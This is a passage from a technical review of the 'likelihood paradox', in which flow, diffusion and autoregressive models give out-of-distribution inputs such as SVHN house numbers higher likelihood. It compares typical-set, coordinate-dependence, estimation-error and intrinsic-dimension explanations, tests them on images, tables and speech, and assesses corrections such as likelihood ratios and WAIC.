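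Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, give a small example of why this happens. They move each sample from a standard two-dimensional Gaussian onto the line x₁ = x₂, keeping its distance from the origin. The samples now all lie on one line, but their log densities under the Gaussian have the same distribution as before, so the likelihood and typicality tests do no better than chance, even with a perfect model. They also prove that every score computed from a single input fails in this way on some out-of-distribution data, so a detector always relies on assumptions about which out-of-distribution data will occur.

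The results of one baseline in the 2019 experiments count against the Gaussian picture. The annulus method, adapted from Choi and colleagues, measures how far an image's latent vector lies from the sphere of radius √D. If house numbers sat near the origin, where samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian rarely fall, this method should detect them. It flagged 35% of SVHN batches of 25 under the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, and none of the MNIST batches under the Glow trained on FashionMNIST. The typicality test flagged every batch in both cases. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that their test benefits from the volume term, which the annulus method ignores. Choi and colleagues had considered typicality as an explanation and decided that it was not a crucial factor.

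### Density depends on the coordinates

Likelihood and typicality tests both start from the density. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that density by itself cannot identify anomalies, even in one dimension and with a perfect model. They reason that an invertible re-encoding of the data keeps all the information, so with unlimited data and model capacity it should not change which inputs a detector flags as anomalous. A perfect classifier meets this requirement because it can decode the input first, but a density threshold does not.

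The simplest case uses the cumulative distribution function. Let x be a number with positive density p, and let

$$u=F(x)=\int_{-\infty}^{x}p(t)\,dt$$

be the probability of a value below x. F always increases, so x can be recovered from u. Its derivative is p(x), and the change-of-variables formula gives the density of u:

$$p_U(u)=\frac{p(x)}{F'(x)}=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)}=1$$

For a standard Gaussian, the density is 0.399 at x = 0 and 0.0044 at x = 3, a ratio of 90. The distribution function F maps these points to 0.5 and 0.99865, and both now have density 1. A value above 3 in the original coordinate still has probability 0.00135, but density no longer ranks the points, because F compresses the region around 3 ninety times as much as the region around 0. The typicality test fails too, since every batch now has an average log density of zero, which equals the entropy. In D dimensions, passing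 each coordinate through its distribution function given the coordinates before it flattens the density in the same way.

A small change to the formula produces any ranking one likes. Choose a positive score s(x), bounded away from zero, and use the coordinate

$$z(x)=\int_{0}^{x}\frac{p(t)}{s(t)}\,dt$$

The density of z is then p divided by p/s, which is s. With many dimensions, changing a single coordinate is enough.

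Less contrived coordinates can matter too. Suppose a colour value x runs from 0 to 1 and a camera stores its square root, a crude version of the brightness curves that real cameras apply. The derivative of √x is 1/(2√x), so storing the square root multiplies the density by 2√x for each colour value in the image. This factor is 1 at x = ¼ and 2 at x = 1. The log-density of an almost white image therefore rises by about one bit per dimension relative to that of an image at quarter brightness, which is nearly as much as the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10.

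Le Lan and Dinh prove that always mapping the data to a standard Gaussian, as flows do, doesn't avoid the problem in two or more dimensions. For any two points, there is an invertible continuous map that exchanges their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The map first makes the distribution uniform, then swaps the points by rotating a small region that contains both, and finally undoes the first step. So two perfect flows could map the same photographs to the same Gaussian, but one could place photograph A closer to the origin than photograph B while the other places B closer.

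Their example in ordinary pixel coordinates is a picture whose pixels are nearly all close to black. About one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. To a viewer, the white pixels are the anomalies. But the near-black pixels are spread over a thousand times as much colour space as the white ones, so both groups have a density of about 0.001. The dark grey pixels have a density of 0.0001, so both density tests flag only them.

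These results show that a density threshold isn't guaranteed to detect anomalies. They don't predict that flows will assign too high a density to house numbers in particular, since all the experiments used the same pixel coordinates and the detector worked when the data sets swapped roles. A correction would need a second density, because the ratio of two densities is the same in all coordinates once the Jacobian factor cancels. But someone has to choose that second density, and the choice amounts to a guess about what the anomalies look like.

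### The case for estimation error

Zhang and colleagues think density would work if flows estimated it correctly. They would not expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even with infinite samples, so they take the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the regions where each distribution has positive density, to be disjoint. A perfect model of CIFAR-10 would then give house numbers zero density, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also point out, and a change of coordinates would leave it at zero. On this view, a flow that gives house numbers high density has estimated the density incorrectly.

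Later summaries sometimes misreport this position. Kim and Yoon cite Zhang and colleagues' paper, along with Le Lan and Dinh's, as showing that the paradox can arise under a perfect model. Zhang and colleagues do give such results, but only under the assumption that the supports overlap, and they present the results as reasons to reject that assumption.

A flow can assign higher likelihood to house numbers than to familiar images and still rarely generate house numbers. Zhang and colleagues show how with a counting example. Suppose the familiar distribution spreads its probability evenly over a million possible images, and there are 10,000 unfamiliar ones. A model moves 1% of the probability from the familiar images to the unfamiliar ones, again spread evenly. Each familiar image now has probability 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ and each unfamiliar image 10⁻⁶, so every unfamiliar image ranks above every familiar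 one. Yet the average log-likelihood of familiar images has dropped only from −13.8155 to −13.8255. With 100 unfamiliar images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to invert the ranking, and only one sample in 10,000 would be unfamiliar.

Kirichenko and colleagues' Proposition 1 already allowed densities like this. The count also shows that the error barely lowers the likelihood of the training data when the unfamiliar images occupy little volume, as smooth images may well do. Zhang and colleagues point out that far more combinations of pixels give a textured picture than a smooth one. The first pixel of a single-colour image determines all the others, while each pixel of a noise image can take any value. In thousands of dimensions, the volumes could differ so much that a flow would in practice never generate an image of a house number.

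The training objective does little to remove the error. Maximum likelihood heavily penalizes a model for giving training images too little density, but it penalizes density elsewhere only because that leaves less probability for the training images. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows directly to separate such pairs, and Zhang and colleagues later did the same with PixelCNN++ for FashionMNIST and MNIST. The PixelCNN++ training raised the AUROC from 0.097 to 1.000 but lowered the average log-likelihood of new FashionMNIST images only from −1,550 to −1,562 nats, a drop of about 0.02 bits per dimension.

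On this view, the typicality test works because it measures how far an image's likelihood is from the training average, and a flow that overestimates the density of unfamiliar images gives them likelihoods far from that average. The test can correct for this estimation error, so the typical set is not needed to explain why it works.

### Do the supports overlap?

The two sides disagree about whether images of house numbers lie within the support of the CIFAR-10 distribution. The typical-set argument requires them to lie there, in a region with high density but tiny total probability. Zhang and colleagues assume that the supports are disjoint. They admit that this assumption is "untestable" and defend it by arguing that the alternative has implausible consequences.

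Some images could therefore have come from either distribution, so no detector could be perfect, but the unavoidable error can be far too small to matter. For example, the two Gaussians from the beginning, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, overlap everywhere, but their samples lie near radii of 55 and 28. A cut at radius 42 separates them with an error rate too low for any experiment to detect.

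Overlap would also mean that a wrong model could be a better detector than a perfect one. If q is the density of the unfamiliar data, the best possible score is the ratio p/q, and a model that learned a density proportional to it would beat one that learned p. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by treating a pretrained Glow as the true distribution and briefly training a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The smaller model fit new samples less well than the original, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45, but had a higher AUROC against CelebA, at 0.98 compared with 0.96.

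Their objection to the typical set itself is stronger. If a coin has a 75% chance of landing heads, the typical set of 100-toss sequences contains those with about 75 heads. It leaves out the all-heads sequence, although that is 3²⁵ times, or about 850 billion times, as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of the 75-head sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more total probability. So a small set that holds nearly all the probability need not exclude the densest points. Excluding them helps detection only if unfamiliar data tend to fall there, as smooth images do under a flow, and we can't learn that from the familiar data alone.

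Le Lan and Dinh defend overlap by noting that even the slightest Gaussian noise makes a density positive everywhere, so a change of coordinates could in principle raise the density of any image. But a positive density can still be very low. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level, and a house number differs from every possible CIFAR-10 photograph by at least ten levels in each colour value. Its true density is then at least 72 bits per dimension below the peak of the noise, and in pixel coordinates a perfect model would still reject it easily. The uniform noise that flows add in training creates no overlap at all, because it never moves one stored image into another's cube.

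This favours Zhang and colleagues on the CIFAR-10 and SVHN pair, but it is less clear for other inputs. For example, a mid-grey square could be a photograph of fog, and we can't tell from a finite data set whether the distribution of photographs includes it.

### High density in a thin region

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, also assume that familiar and unfamiliar images don't overlap. Using only the trained flow, they try to identify regions where its density is high but which contain negligible probability.

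Their argument relies on local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which data can vary around a point. A circle in a plane has a local intrinsic dimension of 1, although each of its points has two coordinates. Natural images are thought to lie near surfaces that have far fewer dimensions than the images have pixels, and simple images near surfaces with even fewer dimensions.

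A model in three dimensions shows how dimension affects density. It is a mixture of two Gaussians that lie far apart. The first has weight 1 − δ and resembles a flat disc, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a tiny ε in the third. The second has weight δ and resembles a needle, with σ in one direction and ε in the other two. At the centres, the ratio of the needle's density to the disc's is

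$$\frac{\delta\,\sigma}{(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon}$$

With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, the needle is about ten times as dense as the disc, although only one sample in a thousand comes from it. The volume around a centre is proportional to ε³(σ/ε)^d, where d is the local intrinsic dimension, so a lower d means a smaller volume. Treating probability as density times volume, a model can therefore assign a low-dimensional region high density but almost no probability.

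Kamkari and colleagues use this to explain why the failure affects only simple unfamiliar images. If a flow trained on digits gave high density to clothes, which vary in more directions, the clothes would take up so much probability that the flow would generate them. The geometry does not explain why the thin region contains house numbers in particular, so they rely on the accounts of Kirichenko, Schirrmeister and their colleagues, in which flows learn local features that simple images share.

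To estimate the dimension, they use the Jacobian of the flow's map from latent vector to image. Each of its D singular values is the factor by which the map stretches or shrinks small steps in one direction. An invertible map has no singular values equal to zero, so they count the values above a threshold τ. They choose τ so that the counts for training images match an estimate from each image's nearest neighbours. The singular values also determine the volume term, which is minus the sum of their logarithms. Small singular values raise the likelihood and lower the count, so a low count can identify images whose likelihood is high because of the volume term.

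The detector accepts an image only if its log-likelihood and estimated dimension are both above their thresholds. The table compares the detector's AUROC with those of the likelihood and the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the log-likelihood changes with the pixels. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) describes the gradient norm as a measure of typicality that performs very well on various benchmarks. Unlike the batch test, the gradient norm works on single images, but its results here were erratic.

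| Flow trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Gradient norm | Likelihood and dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.516 | 0.951 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.538 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.722 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.433 | 0.655 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.156 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.200 | 0.987 |

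Adding the dimension corrects the inversion without breaking the cases that already worked. The method also raised a diffusion model's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.064 to 0.944.

But Kamkari and colleagues compute the AUROC in a way that favours their detector. Using two thresholds allows many detection rates for each false-alarm rate, and they take the highest. One option is always to ignore the dimension, so the combined score can never do worse than the likelihood alone in this comparison. A user without examples of unfamiliar images would have to fix both thresholds in advance and might do less well. The results also don't rule out an explanation based on simplicity, since images with few directions of variation tend to be simple in other ways too.

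Kamkari and colleagues say they disagree with Zhang and colleagues about whether poor fit is to blame. Their flow trained on FashionMNIST gives MNIST digits notably higher likelihoods than its own samples. A flow is by definition a perfect model of its own samples, so they conclude that poor fit can't be the cause. But the flow's own distribution includes the thin, dense region around the digits, which the true distribution of clothes lacks if the two sets don't overlap. In their own account, the flow's density also differs from the true density in a region of tiny volume, which is what Zhang and colleagues mean by estimation error. The disagreement is mostly about whether to call a model poorly fitted when its error barely affects its samples or its likelihood on new images of the kind it was trained on.

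## Testing the explanations on other models and other kinds of data

Comparing CIFAR-10 with SVHN can't by itself separate the explanations, because local prediction, simplicity and low entropy would all give SVHN's house numbers higher likelihoods. If coupling layers cause the inversion, models without them should rank the two sets correctly. If the low entropy of house numbers is enough to cause it, good models of every design should fail on that pair, and inversions should be rare where unfamiliar inputs are no simpler than familiar ones. If the cause is prediction from neighbouring pixels, inversions should also be rare in data whose features have no neighbours, such as the columns of a table.

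### Continuous flows and diffusion models

PixelCNN already fails without coupling layers, but it isn't a flow. A continuous flow is a closer comparison. Its network computes a velocity v(x, t), and the flow moves each point along that velocity from Gaussian noise at time 0 to an image at time 1. To score an image, one runs the motion backwards to find its starting point x(0), and then computes

$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(x(0))-\int_0^1 \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}\right)dt$$

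The trace measures how fast the flow expands the space around the moving point. Expansion spreads probability more thinly, so it lowers the density. Computing the integral, which replaces the volume term, takes many passes through the network for each image.

The same formula applies to diffusion models. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) explains that the usual sampler adds fresh noise at every step, but a deterministic version is itself a continuous flow. The two versions have the same distribution if the network is exact.

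Bomatter and colleagues' continuous flow and Kamkari and colleagues' diffusion model both show the inversion, doing almost as badly as Glow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. This is strong evidence that the inversion doesn't require coupling layers, but weaker evidence that entropy causes it, because diffusion models usually use convolutional networks, which may favour local features for the same reason that Glow does.

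Diffusion models also have trouble telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. In *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the histograms of negative log-likelihood for the two datasets overlapped substantially under a model trained on CIFAR-10. Both the local-feature and the entropy explanation predict this, since the two datasets have similar textures and similar complexity. Two related scores failed on SVHN. The size of the network's noise predictions and the rate at which they change with the noise level were both supposed to be higher for unfamiliar images, but both were lower for house numbers than for photographs.

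### Transformer-based flows

A strong flow without convolutions would be a better test of the local-feature explanation. The obvious candidate is TARFlow, a transformer-based flow from *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024). *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) describes TARFlows as the state of the art among flow architectures for sample fidelity and scalability. Each layer treats the image as a sequence and, in the simple form given in *STARFlow* (2025), transforms the value at position d using only the values before it:

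$$z_d=\frac{x_d-\mu(x_{<d})}{\sigma(x_{<d})}$$

Here μ is a prediction of x_d and σ is the expected size of the error. The order of the sequence alternates from layer to layer. As in a coupling layer, halving the prediction error adds one bit per value to the log-likelihood, but the transformer can predict from distant parts of the image as well as from neighbours.

TARFlow's likelihoods are much better than Glow's. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, list 2.99 bits per dimension for TARFlow and 3.81 for Glow on ImageNet64, a 64-by-64-pixel version of ImageNet. The difference is about 10,000 bits per image. They warn that preprocessing and evaluation choices can change such figures by half a bit per dimension or more, so some of the gap may not come from the models.

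No published work appears to test TARFlow as an OOD detector. Its good likelihoods don't show that it would be a good one, since PixelCNN++ fits CIFAR-10 better than Glow and still gives some OOD images higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. The closest evidence comes from iGPT, a transformer that also gave simple images higher density in Lu and colleagues' tests. TARFlow therefore seems likely to have the same problem, but nobody has measured how strong it would be.

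### Which images newer models rate as densest

Another way to test the explanations is to look for the images a model gives the highest density. Karczewski and colleagues did this with a modified diffusion sampler, which generates an image in the usual way down to a chosen noise level, then continues with only the deterministic part of each step, adding no more noise. If the data were Gaussian, this would produce the clean image with the highest density given the noisy one. Real images aren't Gaussian, but the method still worked on CIFAR-10, where none of the 512 ordinary samples drawn for comparison at each noise level had a higher likelihood than the image from the modified sampler.

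The densest images weren't realistic. Switching at a high noise level gave blank images, and a low level gave blurry pictures. A moderate level gave cartoon-like drawings, although the training sets contained no cartoons. Karczewski and colleagues also blurred test images from FFHQ-256, a set of face photographs. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. The correlation between likelihood and an image's information content, measured by PNG file size, was 97%. They computed it from 1,344 images at seven levels of blur, including very strong blur, so it probably overstates how well file size predicts the ranking of ordinary photographs.

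The blurring experiment is good evidence for the simplicity explanation, because each photograph is its own control. It doesn't show whether smoothness matters more than contrast, since blurring increases smoothness and reduces contrast at the same time. The samples also show that a model can assign very high density to regions it almost never samples from, as Nalisnick and colleagues conjectured for house numbers. They don't show whether the density there is wrong, because a model that overestimates the density of cartoons and an exact Gaussian would both behave this way.

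Guth and colleagues ranked existing photographs instead of generating new images. They trained a network to output the log probability density of a noisy image directly, given the amount of noise. The output's derivative with respect to the image must give the right correction for removing noise, and its derivative with respect to the noise level must be consistent from one level to the next. With enough noise, any distribution of images becomes nearly Gaussian, which fixes the constant that makes the density integrate to one.

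On ImageNet64, densely textured images had the lowest log densities and sparse images the highest. Density changed little with an image's overall brightness but fell as its range of brightness grew, which fits Nalisnick and colleagues' finding that making images greyer raised their density. Two networks trained on separate parts of the data gave each image nearly the same density, so the higher densities of sparse images aren't due to the particular training sample. However, the networks had the same architecture, so they could share errors that come from it.

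Guth and colleagues found that the log densities of real photographs cover a broad range instead of concentrating around one value, which counts against the Gaussian version of the typical-set explanation. Under a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the log densities of samples have a standard deviation of only 39 nats, or 0.02 bits per dimension. Because real photographs vary more widely, a test that accepts only likelihoods near the average must use a wide band or reject many ordinary photographs. Guth and colleagues also found that the number of dimensions in which an image can vary differs greatly from image to image, which supports a premise of Kamkari and colleagues' geometric account. However, they found that some images can vary in every dimension, contrary to the usual assumption that all natural images lie near low-dimensional surfaces.

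*Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026) reports an exception to the usual pattern, an energy model of ImageNet64 that gives sharper images high density and blurrier images low density. Its average likelihood is competitive with that of flow matching, a common way to train continuous flows. The evidence is a display of the test images with the most extreme densities, which is weaker than a test that blurs the same photographs by known amounts. Some of the disagreement may also be about terminology, since the low-density images contain "regular geometric patterns", which could be called texture. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every good likelihood model gives higher density to smooth images.

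Evidence about transformers is limited. *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) ranks ImageNet photographs within each category using SiT, a transformer trained as a continuous flow. The score combines an image's density with its density given the category, and a power ω controls how the two are combined. For hammerhead sharks, the top images at low ω had simple compositions, while those at high ω included more complex scenes and more features typical of the category. This suggests that a flow can prefer simple images even without convolutions, but the paper shows only a few examples.

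### Tables, where inversion is rare

Tables of measurements differ from images in almost every respect relevant to the explanations. They usually have far fewer dimensions, and neighbouring columns need not be related. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested the flow NICE, RealNVP's shift-only predecessor, on all 47 tables of ADBench, a benchmark for anomaly detection. They trained it on half of the normal rows and tested it on the other half and all the anomalies.

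Likelihood alone had a mean AUROC of 0.858, the highest of the 14 detectors, compared with 0.836 for the runner-up. It ranked among the best two detectors on 40% of the tables and fell below 0.5 on only one, "yeast", where it scored 0.465. Kim and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximize its average AUROC on the same tables, so all the averages are probably a little too high. This shouldn't favour the flow much, because they did it for every method.

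They argue that an AUROC below 0.5 shouldn't count as an inversion by itself, because some anomalies are hard for every detector. Under their definition, an inversion occurs if

$$\frac{\#\{i: A_i>A_0\}}{k}>\beta \quad\text{and}\quad \min_{i:\,A_i>A_0}(A_i-A_0)>\gamma$$

where A₀ is the flow's AUROC, A₁ to A_k are those of the k other detectors, and β and γ are thresholds. On "yeast", seven of the 13 detectors beat the flow, one of them by only 0.0002, and eight of the 13 scored below 0.5. The table therefore doesn't count as an inversion, and neither does any other.

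The second condition is lenient, since one detector that barely beats the flow is enough to clear it. Kim and colleagues also checked the mean and maximum gaps, and the verdicts did not change for γ of 0.3 or more. But no detector beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any table, so thresholds that high could not have flagged anything. The AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one of the 47 tables, which is better evidence that inversion is rare and doesn't depend on the definition.

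Coupling layers are neither sufficient nor necessary for inversion, since NICE consists of them and works well on tabular data, while continuous flows lack them and still fail on images. RealNVP is more flexible than NICE but did worse on every averaged measure, so a more expressive flow isn't automatically a better detector. Nalisnick and colleagues' typicality test also did worse than plain likelihood on every averaged measure, as one would expect if few of the anomalies have unusually high likelihoods.

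### Is it the dimension, the entropy or the correlation?

Kim and colleagues attribute the good results to low dimension and weak correlation between columns. Their argument about dimension extends the entropy identity of Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. If the features are independent and the unfamiliar data have sufficiently lower entropy, the lower bound on the likelihood gap becomes more negative in proportion to the number of dimensions.

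The two Gaussians with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 support this argument only in part. With a perfect model of the wider one, the AUROC is 0.20 in two dimensions and 0.02 in ten. More dimensions make the inversion worse, but ten are enough to make it almost complete. Most ADBench tables have fewer than 100 columns, and many of their anomalies would get higher likelihoods than normal rows if they were as narrow as the second Gaussian. The more likely reason for the good results is that anomalies in tables are seldom simpler than normal rows. That would support the entropy explanation only indirectly, because the relation between the entropies is unknown for real tables, as Kim and colleagues note.

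They also reduced the dimension of images using independent component analysis, which rewrites an image as a sum of components that are as independent as possible. They trained a RealNVP with fully connected networks on different numbers of these components.

| Trained on / tested against | AUROC, 1,024 components | AUROC, 30 components |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.231 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.084 | 0.349 |
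| CelebA / SVHN | 0.121 | 0.471 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.852 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.862 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 0.998 | 0.948 |

Using fewer components weakened both the inversion and correct detection in the opposite direction, as the theory predicts. None of the inversions disappeared, even at 30 components. Removing components also removes part of the image, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dimension.

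InternetAds, the table with the most columns, is further evidence that dimension isn't decisive. It has 1,555 columns, about half as many as a CIFAR-10 image has values, and the flow's AUROC was 0.875. Reducing the data to 500 principal components lowered the AUROC to 0.818, but dropping a tenth of those components raised it to 0.858, so the effect of dimension on this table is mixed.

Kim and colleagues measured correlation by estimating each data set's intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points and dividing it by the number of features. Strongly related features give a low ratio. The ratio was 0.004 for CIFAR-10 and 0.002 for SVHN, compared with 0.39 to 0.81 for four example tables. This fits the claim that flows fail where features predict each other well, but the ratio doesn't measure local correlation specifically, and images and tables differ in many other ways.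 Kim and colleagues also report that 82% of the 28 tables on which the flow ranked third or lower had ratios below 0.5, but this means little without the same percentage for the other 19 tables.

Tables with tens of thousands of strongly correlated columns, such as gene measurements, would be a sharper test. Kim and colleagues left them out because such data normally need specialized preprocessing.

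One of Kim and colleagues' synthetic experiments supports the estimation-error explanation. They trained flows on one Gaussian and tested them against another with a different mean but the same entropy. A perfect model would detect the difference, and more dimensions should make this easier, but NICE's AUROC fell towards 0.5 as the number of dimensions grew into the thousands. The failure disappeared when they replaced the network's ReLU-like activation functions with the hyperbolic tangent, and in most cases also when they swapped the two Gaussians. Entropy can't explain the failure, since both Gaussians had the same entropy. The network's design determined whether the flow assigned useful densities to data it hadn't seen, as Kirichenko and colleagues argue for images. However, Kim and colleagues didn't observe the effect in real data.

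### Speech: a weak signal without an inversion

Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a continuous flow to find mispronounced sounds. They used F5-TTS, a speech generator trained on about 100,000 hours of recordings, to score individual speech sounds in 9.1 hours of recordings of American children. To score one sound, they ran the whole utterance backwards through the flow but added up the trace only over the part containing that sound, using the rest as context.

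The log-likelihood separated correct from incorrect sounds with an AUROC of 0.641. Comparing it with the likelihood under a second condition raised the AUROC to 0.668. The Gaussian term alone reached only 0.545, so most of the useful information came from the change in volume. A score based on the distance from the shell where Gaussian samples fall reached 0.578, which again gives little support to the Gaussian typical-set account. The best likelihood-free score measures the straightness of the flow's path from noise to speech. It reached 0.738, well below the 0.915 of a method based on speech recognition.

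Cao and colleagues conclude that continuous flows suffer from the "likelihood paradox" in speech too. Their example is a mispronunciation of the vowel in "cat" that got a higher likelihood than the correct version. But one example doesn't show an inversion. The AUROC was 0.641, which means the likelihood ranked the sounds poorly but still put most such pairs in the right order, with about 36% in the wrong order.

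Both the entropy and the local-feature explanations roughly predict this. A mispronounced vowel is about as complex as a correct one and has similar fine structure, so neither should score much higher than the other. The support is modest, because the correct sounds weren't samples from the training distribution. They came from children reading aloud, while F5-TTS was trained on a broad mixture of speech. The score also covers only a segment of each recording.

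### A network filter tested on images

*FlowGuard* proposes a likelihood filter for energy networks but tests it only on CIFAR-10, so its results don't extend the evidence to network traffic. A continuous flow trained on those photographs detected the synthetic queries of two attacks with AUROCs of about 0.92 and 1.00. At the chosen threshold, the filter caught 96.5% and 100% of the queries, respectively, but also rejected 17% of the legitimate images.

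The attacks generate their queries from random noise, and flows easily detect noise-like images. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) likewise finds that a density model of greyscale ImageNet64 pictures assigns low density to noise-like synthetic images. The result on these attacks is therefore compatible with all the explanations and does little to decide between them. The test also used only 200 queries and 200 legitimate images per attack, with a single run for each condition. No attacker tried to raise the likelihood of the queries, which might be possible by sending smoother images.

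*FlowGuard* instead attributes its success to synthetic queries occupying a lower-dimensional region than real traffic and therefore getting lower likelihoods. In Kamkari and colleagues' analysis of images, however, a flow can give a region very high density precisely because it has few dimensions. Without experiments on real traffic, we can't tell whether attack queries would fall below the threshold or well above it.

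## Correcting the score: what each method removes and where it breaks

If low-level statistics contaminate the likelihood, removing them should fix the pairs of data sets that a flow misranks and do little harm to the pairs it already ranks correctly. Subtracting a compressor's code length and keeping only Glow's final scale both fix the ranking of CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Other corrections remove different things, and few fix the misranked pairs without much harm to the rest.

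### Dividing by a model of the background

Ren and colleagues assume that an input has two independent parts: a background that follows general statistics, and a semantic part with patterns specific to the training data. They train one model p on the familiar data and a second model p₀, with the same architecture, on damaged copies. To make a copy, they replace each value, with probability μ, by a different value chosen at random. The score is

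$$\mathrm{LLR}(x)=\log p(x)-\log p_0(x)$$

and a low score marks an input as OOD. If both models describe the background equally well, it cancels, and only the semantic part affects the score.

The idea came from work on bacterial DNA. A network trained to predict each letter of a sequence from the letters before it gave likelihoods that separated known from unknown bacteria with an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the share of letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. A new bacterium could therefore get a high likelihood because of its GC-content, even if it had none of the patterns typical of the known ones. This shows that a crude statistic can also distort likelihoods in data other than images.

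For images, the division can remove most of the advantage that easily predicted pixels have over moderately predictable ones. Suppose μ is 0.2 and the background model, despite the noise, predicts the clean image as accurately as the main model. If the main model gives a colour value probability q, the background model gives it 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q)/255. A value with q = 0.9 then adds 0.32 bits to the score, and one with q = 0.05 adds 0.30 bits. Only very improbable values lower the score, with q = 0.0001 subtracting 3.1 bits.

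This removes the reward for smoothness, but it would hardly separate house numbers from photographs, because the main model assigns reasonable probability to most values in both. Any real detection has to come from patterns that the noise stops the background model from learning, so the noise level matters. Ren and colleagues tune it, along with a penalty on large weights, using a second set of unfamiliar images. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, they used greyscale copies of CIFAR-10. They also show that simulated unfamiliar data can be used for tuning, and report that a μ between 0.1 and 0.2 works well in most of their experiments. Serrà and colleagues object to the two extra settings and to the requirement that both models capture the background equally well.

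Ren and colleagues report a large improvement over the plain likelihood on images, but they used PixelCNN++, which is not a flow. Later reruns gave conflicting results. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, with 20% of the pixels perturbed (μ = 0.2), Kim and Yoon got an AUROC of 0.851 from a residual flow and 0.848 from Glow. Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues (2021) perturbed the same share of pixels in *InFlow* and got 0.224.

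The entropy identity suggests why the method is so fragile. As with the compressor, the entropy of the unfamiliar data Q cancels, and the average score is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\mathrm{LLR}]=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p_0)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)$$

Training on damaged copies does not control how badly p₀ fits unfamiliar images. If p₀ fits them much worse than p does, they score high and pass as familiar.

### Subtracting the disagreement between models

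Choi and colleagues leave the low-level statistics in the score and penalize uncertainty instead. They train five Glows from different starting points and compute the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, or WAIC:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x)=\operatorname{mean}_\theta \log p_\theta(x)-\operatorname{Var}_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$$

Here θ indexes the five models. An image gets a low score if its average likelihood is low or if its likelihood varies widely across the models.

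The first term can't fix the inversion, since Nalisnick and colleagues measured a gap of about 2,290 nats between SVHN and CIFAR-10 and found that averaging five Glows barely changed it. The variance has to correct it, but the spread between models can be small relative to the likelihoods. If the models gave identical likelihoods to each CIFAR-10 image, a standard deviation of 48 nats on SVHN would cancel the gap, because 48 squared is about 2,300. That standard deviation is only 0.02 bits per dimension, which is compatible with Schirrmeister and colleagues' finding that Glows trained on different data rank images in nearly the same order.

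Squaring also makes the score depend on the unit. Converting nats to bits multiplies the mean by 1.44 and the variance by 2.08, which can change the ranking. The formula gives no reason to prefer either unit.

In Choi and colleagues' experiments, WAIC rejected the SVHN house numbers and did far better than measuring a latent vector's distance from the shell of radius 55.4. This surprised them because, on ensembles of ten Gaussians fitted to Gaussian samples, WAIC fell steadily with distance from the centre, as the likelihood does, so it shouldn't detect images that lie too close to the centre. Their Glow models placed CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA at average radii between 42 and 54, all inside the shell. But the radii varied more from model to model for SVHN and CelebA than for CIFAR-10, and WAIC detected this difference.

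This is evidence of estimation error. If every model had learned the true density exactly, they would all assign the same likelihood to each image, the variance would be zero, and WAIC would reduce to the plain likelihood. The method works only if the models' errors differ on unfamiliar images, and convolutional networks trained on the same data may well have the same errors. Training also takes five times as much compute.

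### Modelling several statistics together

Another approach keeps the uncorrected likelihood but doesn't treat a high value as evidence that an image is in-distribution. *Density of States Estimation for Out of Distribution Detection* (Morningstar and colleagues, 2021) and *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (Osada, Takahashi and Nishide, 2024) use a small second model that takes several statistics of each image as input. According to Kim and Yoon, the statistics used in this line of work include the density of the latent vector, the Jacobian determinant and the image's compressed size.

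Kim and Yoon reimplemented the version by Osada and colleagues, which fits a mixture of three Gaussians to two numbers for each familiar image, the log density of its latent vector and the length of its PNG file. The method flags images whose pair of numbers has low density under the mixture, so it can flag a house number with an unusually small file even if its likelihood is high. It works like a typicality test in two dimensions and, like that test, can't detect unfamiliar images whose statistics fall in the usual range.

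### Testing groups of images

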